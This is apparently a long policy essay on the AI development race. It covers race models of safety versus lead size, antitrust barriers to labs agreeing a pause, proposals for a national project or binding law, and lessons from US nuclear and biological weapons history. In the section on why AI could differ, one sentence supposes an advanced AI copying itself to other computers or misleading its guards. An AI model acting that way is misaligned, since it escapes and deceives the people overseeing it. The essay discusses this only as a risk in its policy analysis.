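*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) found that this depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. The paper adds luck, so a team that is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 88% when it is 20.

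Teams can relax if they learn they are far apart, but they will cut corners if they learn they are close. In one simulation by Emery and colleagues, making capabilities public raised the risk only when *m* was above about 6. They expect a more decisive race if progress comes mainly from adding compute to known methods, and a less decisive one if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

The effect of letting outside evaluators publish what they find inside the labs may depend on how close the labs are, which complicates the case for it. Publication could calm the race if it showed that one lab was well ahead, but it could make two labs more reckless if it showed that they were level, although labs already learn a lot about each other from released models.

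Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the losers' systems are dangerous too, the overall risk rises, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful. This version is probably more realistic for an industry where several companies run powerful models at the same time.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied whether a bigger gap between leader and follower can end a race. In their model, two countries make discoveries at random times, and neither knows how many it needs to reach a decisive form of AI. New technology sometimes causes accidents that hurt both countries. The leader can offer to share its older discoveries if the follower stays out of the race, much as countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

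If ordinary AI advances aren't very valuable, a country that is far enough behind gives up or accepts the leader's offer to share. If they are more valuable and the final prize is large, a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too big. In one example, both countries accept a deal when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader sees no need to share. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, the race continues whatever the gap.

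Stafford and Trager write about countries, but a lab can also profit from each new model long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The large sums investors are putting into AI suggest that these profits are a strong reason to keep developing models. Stafford and Trager's theoretical model doesn't include a choice of how much to spend on safety, so it offers little evidence about how careful the competitors would be.

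Emery and colleagues describe another model, published by Stafford and others in 2021, in which a bigger gap makes a disaster less likely if enmity is low and more likely if enmity is high. This contradicts the rule that safety rises with *D*/*e*. It also suggests that a wide lead over China could be dangerous if the two countries are very hostile, even if American labs stop competing with each other.

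### How close the labs are

The top American labs scored close together on public tests in 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about level on its general index. Unreleased models could be further apart, but Anthropic doesn't seem to think it has much of a lead. In June it wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is", which means that the front-runner's lead is shorter than any useful pause. If that lead is one month and the national lead is six months, the proportions match those in the example of the two American labs and the Chinese one.

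In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks none of the labs could be confident the others would follow.

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support international limits on the pace of development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down.

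Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, also calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But the labs he describes won't slow down without some assurance that their competitors won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, the situation is closer to what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

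Labs in a trust dilemma mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties for cheating. The labs' public statements fit a trust dilemma, but a company that planned to cheat would make the same statements.

### Investors

Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion when their leaders called for a slowdown in September. AI stocks fell that week. He cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurt the labs' business could hurt the whole economy.

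Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in stocks. This gives politicians a reason unrelated to China to fear a slowdown, and a bigger national lead wouldn't remove that reason.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay the company's listing. Anthropic went public on November 19, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its managers now see every day, in the share price, how investors react to their decisions. A falling price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who are paid partly in stock.

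The listing could also make it easier for Anthropic to slow down, since a company with plenty of cash can survive longer with lower sales. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can legally weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. If they chose caution, they would still have to explain to investors why a competitor had the better model.

### The law on agreeing to slow down

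Competing companies usually can't solve this problem by making a deal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their purpose. Agreements to limit output are one of those kinds, and a promise by several labs to stop developing and releasing models closely resembles such an agreement.

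Courts might not accept safety as a reason for labs to limit competition. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market, but a lab could spend years in litigation before finding out.

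He considers several versions of a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models. The table also includes his alternative, a legal requirement.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low | Competitors can carry on |
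| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Medium | One lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| The labs sign an agreement with each other | High | A court may find it illegal whatever its purpose |
| A law requires every lab to pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

The labs can't avoid the problem by strengthening their agreement. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to work, but they would also help prove that competitors had made a deal.

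On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely what executives said in public, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei wrote that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. A court may decide that similar public statements don't amount to an agreement,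 but until then a company's lawyers have a reason to advise it not to discuss a slowdown at all.

The government has offered little help. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). When the companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

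Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators tried earlier in the year to include a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition, which is a good reason to keep any permission narrow. The agencies can already review a company's plans on request, but Just Security notes that this often takes months, and a lab's lead may not last that long.

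Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI and smaller companies aren't members. Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law has also kept the labs from responding together to distillation. If so, the law makes it harder for them both to protect the national lead and to spend it on safety.

### A single national project

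Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to join a government-led project by about 2027 or 2028, probably through something short of nationalization. Such a project would remove the American rival from the example above and raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.6. The labs also wouldn't need to reach an agreement as competitors, since they would be working for the same project.

Pooling the labs' compute would give the project more room to slow down. With Parrack's nine-to-one ratio and the conversion used earlier for pacing, a project with all of America's AI compute could do research about three times as fast as a Chinese project with all of China's. It could keep its lead while working at about a third of its full speed.

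But a merger removes only the pressure from other American labs. The government would still want to beat China, and it might value speed more than the companies did, because it could use new models as weapons as well as sell them. In the extended model, if both had the same huge lead, a government with a *b* of 4 would choose a safety level of about 0.63, while a company with a *b* of 1 would choose complete safety.

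A single project would also give a lot of power to the few people who ran it. Employees who thought it was reckless would have no competing American lab to join, and outsiders would have no other frontier models to compare its models with. China might see the project as an attempt to win permanently, which would increase hostility between the two countries just as the American labs stopped competing.

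### Rules that cover every lab

A law could provide much of the benefit of a merger while keeping the labs separate. If it required a safety level of 0.6 from every American lab, the leader's American rival could no longer win by cutting corners on safety, and the Chinese lab would still be too far behind to try. The law would also largely remove the antitrust problem because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

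In the example, 0.6 is also the strictest rule that works. If Congress required 0.8, the Chinese lab could win by setting its own safety just below 0.2, and the chance of disaster would return to about 80%. This is the best argument for Johnson's fear that a moratorium would hand the lead to China, but it applies only to rules stricter than the lead allows. Under a binding law, a longer lead over China becomes useful because Congress can raise the standard as the gap grows.

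The law would have to apply to every lab near the frontier. If it exempted the rival 0.1 behind, the leader would have to cut its safety back to 0.2 to avoid losing, which would break the law. Fortune (2026) reports that this is why labs want rules that apply to all of them at once, along with a neutral way to verify a slowdown.

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. It would also require labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The speed limits and pacing rules address the race most directly, since a lab can pass an audit and still do its research as fast as possible.

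Real precautions are harder to measure than *s*. A law can require a test or limit how much compute a lab uses for research, but labs may respond by competing harder on whatever the law doesn't cover. Audits may also favor established companies, though Congress could partly address this by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models.

### A race to the top

Amodei doesn't want to rely on legislation alone. He founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company could make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other labs can adopt, and it tries to attract good researchers by behaving responsibly. When candidates join because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more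 interested in the practice.

Precautions reduce a lab's capability less if they also attract better researchers and more customers. Suppose careful labs regain half of the lost capability this way. The limit that each rival places on the leader's safety level then doubles, so the leader in the example can choose a level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. To reach 0.6, it would have to regain two-thirds of the lost capability.

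That may be realistic for practices that researchers and customers can see and that take little time, such as publishing research or testing models more thoroughly. It is less realistic for a long delay. Some researchers might admire a lab that stopped training new models for six months, but many would want to work with the best models, and customers could buy those from a competitor.

Amodei's evidence comes mainly from his experience recruiting for Anthropic, and he has an interest in believing the company's strategy works. The strategy works best for the leading lab, and he admits that the leading lab speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. But each time it gives up part of its lead, it loses some of the influence that is supposed to make other labs follow.

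## What leading countries did with earlier military leads

If the US government took charge of frontier AI, it would have the authority to slow every lab at once, but it might not choose to use it. Earlier leads in weapons are some of the best evidence on whether it would, because many of the relevant memos, meeting notes and intelligence estimates are now public. In five of the seven American cases below, the United States pressed on even though it was ahead. In the other two it held back, once together with the Soviet Union and once alone.

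### The atomic bomb after the German threat ended

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would build one first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent an intelligence team called the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the mission's scientific leader Samuel Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

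American leaders believed him. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) argues that Groves's team collected enough evidence to convince even people with a deep faith in German science. But in *“Always” the target*, Makhijani (1995) concludes from archival documents that the discovery "made no difference" to the project.

Officials recorded several reasons to continue work on the bomb. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a note Groves made in March 1945 after talking to the undersecretary of war. They had agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but that the work still had to go ahead. Groves also warned that refusing to use the bomb would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorized it. Makhijani reports that James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, told President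 Roosevelt the same month that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Harry Truman, who became president in April, had tried to investigate the project as a senator.

Some officials were never thinking only of Germany. At a meeting in May 1943, Groves and other planners preferred to drop the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more from a dud. Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan". That may be too strong, since Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports that he later recalled Roosevelt being willing in December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany. In memoir extracts in Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption* (2025), Groves writes that the government made the project an all-out effort in order to end the war.

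Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project in December 1944 because the German threat had gone. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he asked others why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others wanted to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

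The United States was still fighting Japan, so its leaders had a reason to finish the bomb even without a race. Researchers who joined an AI project to beat China might find, as Rotblat did, that the project no longer depended on the race they had joined it to win.

### The nuclear monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test. American officials had expected it to take about twice as long. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) put the most probable date at mid-1953 and called mid-1950 "remotely possible". Analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, according to Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on its detection.

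Houghton thinks the estimate was so bad because the government had dismantled Groves's intelligence organization after the war and was slow to replace it. Analysts had little information from inside the Soviet Union, so they guessed from the American and German experience. Burr adds that spying on the American program saved the Soviets a year or two.

An error of this size could ruin a plan to spend a lead. Suppose Truman had stopped all work on nuclear weapons for two years in July 1948, expecting to be about three years ahead when it resumed. The Soviet Union would have tested its bomb just over halfway through the pause. The United States would still have had about 50 bombs, but it would have lost the monopoly it was counting on.

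Some officials wanted to use the lead to bring the atomic bomb under control. Less than two weeks after Truman took office, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him that American leadership had placed "a certain moral responsibility upon us". Stimson (1945) added that control would require more thorough inspections than any country had contemplated. In September he urged Truman to approach the Soviets directly, because they would become more suspicious if the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

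The Soviets showed little eagerness to discuss atomic energy. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side put the subject last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

The main American offer was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. The plan grew out of a State Department committee's report, which called for an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous nuclear work. The report relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto.

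Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, and only after each stage of international control was working. The Soviets made a counterproposal five days later to ban the bomb first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the following six months, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

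With the Baruch Plan, the United States came as close as any leader in these cases to offering up its whole lead. But the Soviets would have had to accept inspectors and abandon their own project while the Americans still had bombs, and American scientists would still have known how to make more. Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a commanding lead has a similar problem. He could reply that Stalin expected to catch up within a few years, and that China would have no such hope once the United States was close to superintelligence. For that to work, China would have to believe both that it couldn't catch up and that it couldn't stop the Americans by force.

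The table shows how the arsenals grew. The American figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the Soviet ones are estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons | American explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
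| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 73 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 869 | 17,304 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 | 10,948 |

The United States built few bombs in the first two years after the war, more because of reactor trouble and departing scientists than out of restraint. Production rose quickly in 1948 and 1949, when officials still expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. It rose much faster after the Soviet test, which helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper calling for massive military spending.

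### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test also started an argument about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, met in October 1949, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. A ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

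Oppenheimer and five others signed a statement that the hydrogen bomb "should never be produced". At a hearing in 1954, he confirmed that this meant opposing the program itself and not just the rush to build the bomb (Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*). The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. Fermi told the same hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

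The committee argued that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate against any Soviet attack, including one with hydrogen bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviets alone to have the hydrogen bomb. Truman decided on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted only a few minutes. He asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he told them to go ahead with the American one.

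When Truman was deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, neither he nor his advisers knew how far the Soviets had got with theirs. The US lead of 170 to one in atomic bombs didn't settle the question, because Truman worried that the Soviets might already be ahead on the new weapon. AI could produce the same problem repeatedly, since a country that is well ahead with today's models may still fear that its rival will find the next important method first.

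The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union did. Herbert York, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, later argued that the United States could safely have waited, because it could have caught up quickly if the Soviets had tested one first. But Soviet scientists had started working on the idea before Truman decided to pursue it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and would have continued anyway.

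### Missiles after the gap disappeared

John F. Kennedy won the presidency in 1960 after warning that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in long-range missiles. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, they cut that estimate to between 10 and 25. The real number was even lower, and the United States had several times as many, as well as missiles on submarines and hundreds of long-range bombers. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike.

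The administration went on with a large build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched missiles. Its stockpile peaked that year at 31,255 warheads, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010).

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, explaining the decision in a September 1967 speech, said that the United States had more weapons than it needed. In 1961 he had seen no evidence that the Soviets planned to build a large missile force, but he had planned for the possibility because they had the factories to do it and new American missiles would take years to build.

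Politics also affected how many missiles the United States built. The Air Force wanted thousands of its new Minuteman missiles, while some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. McNamara chose about 1,000, and reportedly told Kennedy he couldn't take a smaller number to Congress.

Better estimates of the Soviet Union's current strength did little to restrain the American build-up, because its supporters now justified it by the strength they expected the Soviet Union to have later. The build-up may also have made that Soviet growth more likely. After 1962 the Soviet Union began a large build-up of its own, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

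### Several warheads on one missile

In August 1968 the United States first tested MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. It first deployed them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later.

This time the United States had an unusually good opportunity to trade its lead. Talks on limiting nuclear weapons began in November 1969, before the Soviets had tested a MIRV. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge President Nixon to propose that both countries suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. Nixon's negotiators offered to ban MIRVs, but with on-site inspections that the Soviets were almost certain to refuse. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up. Neither country accepted the other's terms.

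The SALT agreement of May 1972 capped missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had justified multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. It signed a treaty limiting those defenses on the same day as SALT, yet it kept deploying MIRVs. By then they were also meant to make up for the larger number of Soviet missiles.

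The American lead in MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, was temporary and ended up harming American security. Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads each, so once the Soviets had mastered MIRVs, American planners began to worry that a first strike could destroy their missiles on the ground. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. An AI lab that develops a dangerous capability first and expects a rival to have it within months should ask whether it will be better off when both have it.

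### Stopping nuclear tests together

The United States and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing from November 1958 to September 1961, as did Britain. In 1958, the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It carried out 77 tests that year, many of them just before the pause began.

President Eisenhower accepted the halt for two main reasons. Radioactive fallout from open-air tests was frightening people in the United States and around the world. His new science advisory committee also told him in 1958 that a halt would benefit the country militarily, because American warhead designs were ahead and the Soviets needed tests to catch up. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, disagreed.

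Checking compliance with a test ban looked possible at first. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb from debris in the air, and in August 1958 experts from both sides agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect most explosions above five kilotons. New data soon showed that small underground tests would be harder to identify, and the talks on a permanent treaty stalled over inspections.

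The agreement halted tests but not production, so the American stockpile still tripled between 1958 and 1961. Los Alamos also used the halt to run a few dozen tiny experiments to check that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off by accident. This safety work was a small part of what the laboratory did.

The Soviet Union ended the halt in nuclear testing with little warning after preparing in secret, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. One of them, at roughly 50 megatons, was the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States tested underground two weeks after the Soviets resumed, but took almost eight months to begin a large series of tests in the air. The United States had kept its lead in weapons throughout, so the surprise did little lasting harm. Two years later both countries agreed to a treaty banning all nuclear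 tests except those underground.

A similar halt in AI training would be harder to check, because a secret training run leaves no debris in the air. The leader would also need to be ready to resume training quickly.

### Giving up biological weapons alone

In November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. Three months later he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The country had run a large program since the Second World War, and its trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that germs released from aircraft could spread over vast areas. It had poor intelligence on the Soviet program, so it didn't know whether it was ahead, or by how much.

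Nixon's advisers told him that biological weapons had little military use because they worked slowly, depended on the weather and might infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It also had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that would let a poor country threaten a rich one. Nixon said publicly that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

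His decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had really stopped.

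The United States gave up its whole lead and got nothing in return from the Soviet Union, the outcome Johnson fears from an AI moratorium. Still, the decision probably did the country little harm, because it never needed the weapons it destroyed. The secret Soviet program did endanger the whole world, and no one can know whether it would have been smaller had the Americans continued.

### What separates the two groups

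| Case | American lead | What officials knew of the rival | What the United States did | Main reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Germany had no serious bomb project | Accurate | Finished and used the bomb | Ending the war with Japan, fear of an inquiry |
| Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Four years | Too optimistic by almost four years | Offered international control, kept building | Distrust of a ban without inspections |
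| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | 170 atomic bombs to one | Very little about Soviet hydrogen bomb work | Built it | The Soviets might get it first |
| Missiles after 1961 | Nine warheads to one | Accurate on current missiles | Built over 1,700 missiles | The Soviets might build many later |
| MIRVs, 1968–72 | About five years | The Soviets had not tested any | Deployed them | Soviet defenses, then Soviet missile numbers |
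| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Eight warheads to one | Most large tests detectable | Stopped along with the Soviets | Fallout, a halt would preserve the lead |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Unknown | Very little | Stopped alone | Little military use, risk of spread |

The size of a country's lead is a poor guide to whether it kept developing a weapon or gave it up. The United States kept developing nuclear weapons while it had a monopoly on them, and it gave up biological weapons without knowing whether it was ahead.

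Military value explains more. Officials thought that atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and missiles could decide a war, while biological weapons added little for a country that already had the others. More tests would have produced better warheads, but the existing designs were good enough to threaten any enemy. This is a reason to doubt that a country would slow down on its way to superintelligence, because people who want to beat China to it usually expect it to be more valuable than any earlier weapon.

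However, a weapon's perceived value depends partly on who judges it. The General Advisory Committee thought the hydrogen bomb would add little and the Joint Chiefs thought it was essential, even though both had the same information about the American arsenal. Eisenhower and Nixon each listened to advisers outside the organizations that ran the weapons programs. Truman also had such advisers but rejected their advice.

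In the cases of restraint, the leading country also had less to give up by stopping. By 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent about $2 billion, and officials dreaded telling Congress that it had produced nothing. By contrast, ending the biological program meant closing or converting a few sites, and the test halt let the weapons factories and laboratories stay open. In this respect, a long stop at a modern AI lab would be much closer to stopping the Manhattan Project, especially if the lab also stopped sales.

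Rivalry between the armed services mostly encouraged building weapons. The Air Force had Minuteman missiles and the Navy had its own missiles on submarines, so each had a reason to defend its share of the budget, and both got multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). By contrast, the Army's Chemical Corps, which had run the biological weapons program, had few powerful allies elsewhere in the military.

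Better intelligence about a rival had surprisingly little effect on whether the leading country slowed down. U.S. officials believed the evidence in 1944 that Germany was behind on the atomic bomb, and in 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind on missiles, but they continued their own programs both times. In 1969 they knew little about the Soviet biological weapons program and ended their own offensive program anyway. Information about the rival seems to matter most when a country has already decided that it would hold back if the other did, as with nuclear tests. Measuring the AI gap with China more accurately would make a slowdown safer, but these cases give little reason to expect it to cause one.

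Military leads made it easier for Eisenhower and Nixon to hold back. Eisenhower could accept a halt to nuclear testing partly because American warheads were more advanced than Soviet ones, and Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones. A country with a large lead in AI might give up some uses that added little to its power, which would be easier than slowing the research that produces the lead.

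### The nonproliferation precedent

American military power backs the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner credits that system to America's lead, calls it "the only path that's been shown to work", and wants to copy it for AI.

The timing doesn't fit Aschenbrenner's argument very well. The American lead was greatest between 1945 and 1949, when the Baruch Plan failed. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all built nuclear bombs by 1964. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test and sounded out the Soviets about joint action, but President Johnson decided against a strike. The military superiority that Aschenbrenner relies on did not stop China, a much weaker rival, from building a bomb.

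The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and the treaty followed in 1968. By CNDP's estimate, the Soviets already had more than 6,000 warheads in 1965. Neither superpower wanted more countries to get the bomb, and the Soviets were particularly worried about West Germany. The treaty therefore owed a lot to the Soviet Union, which had caught up enough to defend itself and had its own interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

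American leadership helped keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. In 1963, Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Promises of American protection persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan that they didn't need their own, and American pressure helped stop programs in South Korea and Taiwan. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the nonproliferation system would collapse without the American-led order, because allies who no longer trusted American guarantees would rush to build bombs.

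Offering help with civilian nuclear technology was less reliable. India used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. AI models are even easier to repurpose, so sharing the benefits of superintelligence might also spread the danger.

The Center for Global Security Research (2025) reports that some experts credit treaties with keeping the peace among nuclear powers, that others credit the balance of power between them, and that both are eroding. A task force report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) recommends that the United States renew its guarantees to allies while also pursuing pragmatic diplomacy with China and Russia.

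The nuclear treaty that Aschenbrenner cites does support a smaller claim, that a leading country and its main rival can work together to keep a dangerous technology from everyone else. The United States and China might do this with AI that could help terrorists make biological weapons, which is the agreement Amodei considers most feasible. But Aschenbrenner would be asking China to accept permanent inferiority, which the treaty did not require of the Soviet Union.

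### Why AI could be different

Seven famous cases can't give reliable odds. All of them are American, six involve the same rival, and a decision in one often led to the next. Hindsight also makes a wasted chance in 1949 or 1970 look more obvious than it was at the time. Programs that officials quietly dropped get less attention from historians, so the list may make restraint look rarer than it was.

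None of the leading countries had to slow down to stop its own weapons from acting against it. A hydrogen bomb can explode by accident, but it can't copy itself to another country's computers or mislead the people guarding it, as an advanced AI system might. The United States could make nuclear weapons safer while building more of them, and from 1962 it fitted electronic locks to many of those in Europe. If AI researchers can do most of their safety work alongside development, they may not need to give up much of a lead. If they need to stop and understand one system before building the next, the nuclear cases include no example of a government allowing such a pause.

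Restraint should be more attractive when a weapon also endangers the country that has it, and the record supports this a little. The two cases in which the United States held back were nuclear testing and biological weapons. Fallout from American tests reached American children, and an epidemic could have spread back to the country that started it.

The Manhattan Project's scientists faced a more extreme version of the problem when they wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't and went ahead with the test. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, but a president who thinks the danger is imaginary would have as little reason to wait as those scientists did.

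## What American labs and the White House have done about slowing down

In 2026, OpenAI paused training after security failures, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But both companies kept releasing stronger models, and Anthropic's models were improving faster than a year earlier. The White House asked the labs for audits but did not ask for delays.

A lab that delays training its next model gives up some of its lead and gains time to study the models it already has, while a lab that only delays a release can continue its research. An outside audit doesn't require a delay, although the auditor may find a reason for one.

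### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behavior and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait. Some of the public had already used a version of the model in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had been running it since February. The seven months between training and release made GPT-4 safer to use but did not delay the research. During the testing, in November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which drew Google and others into a much faster race.

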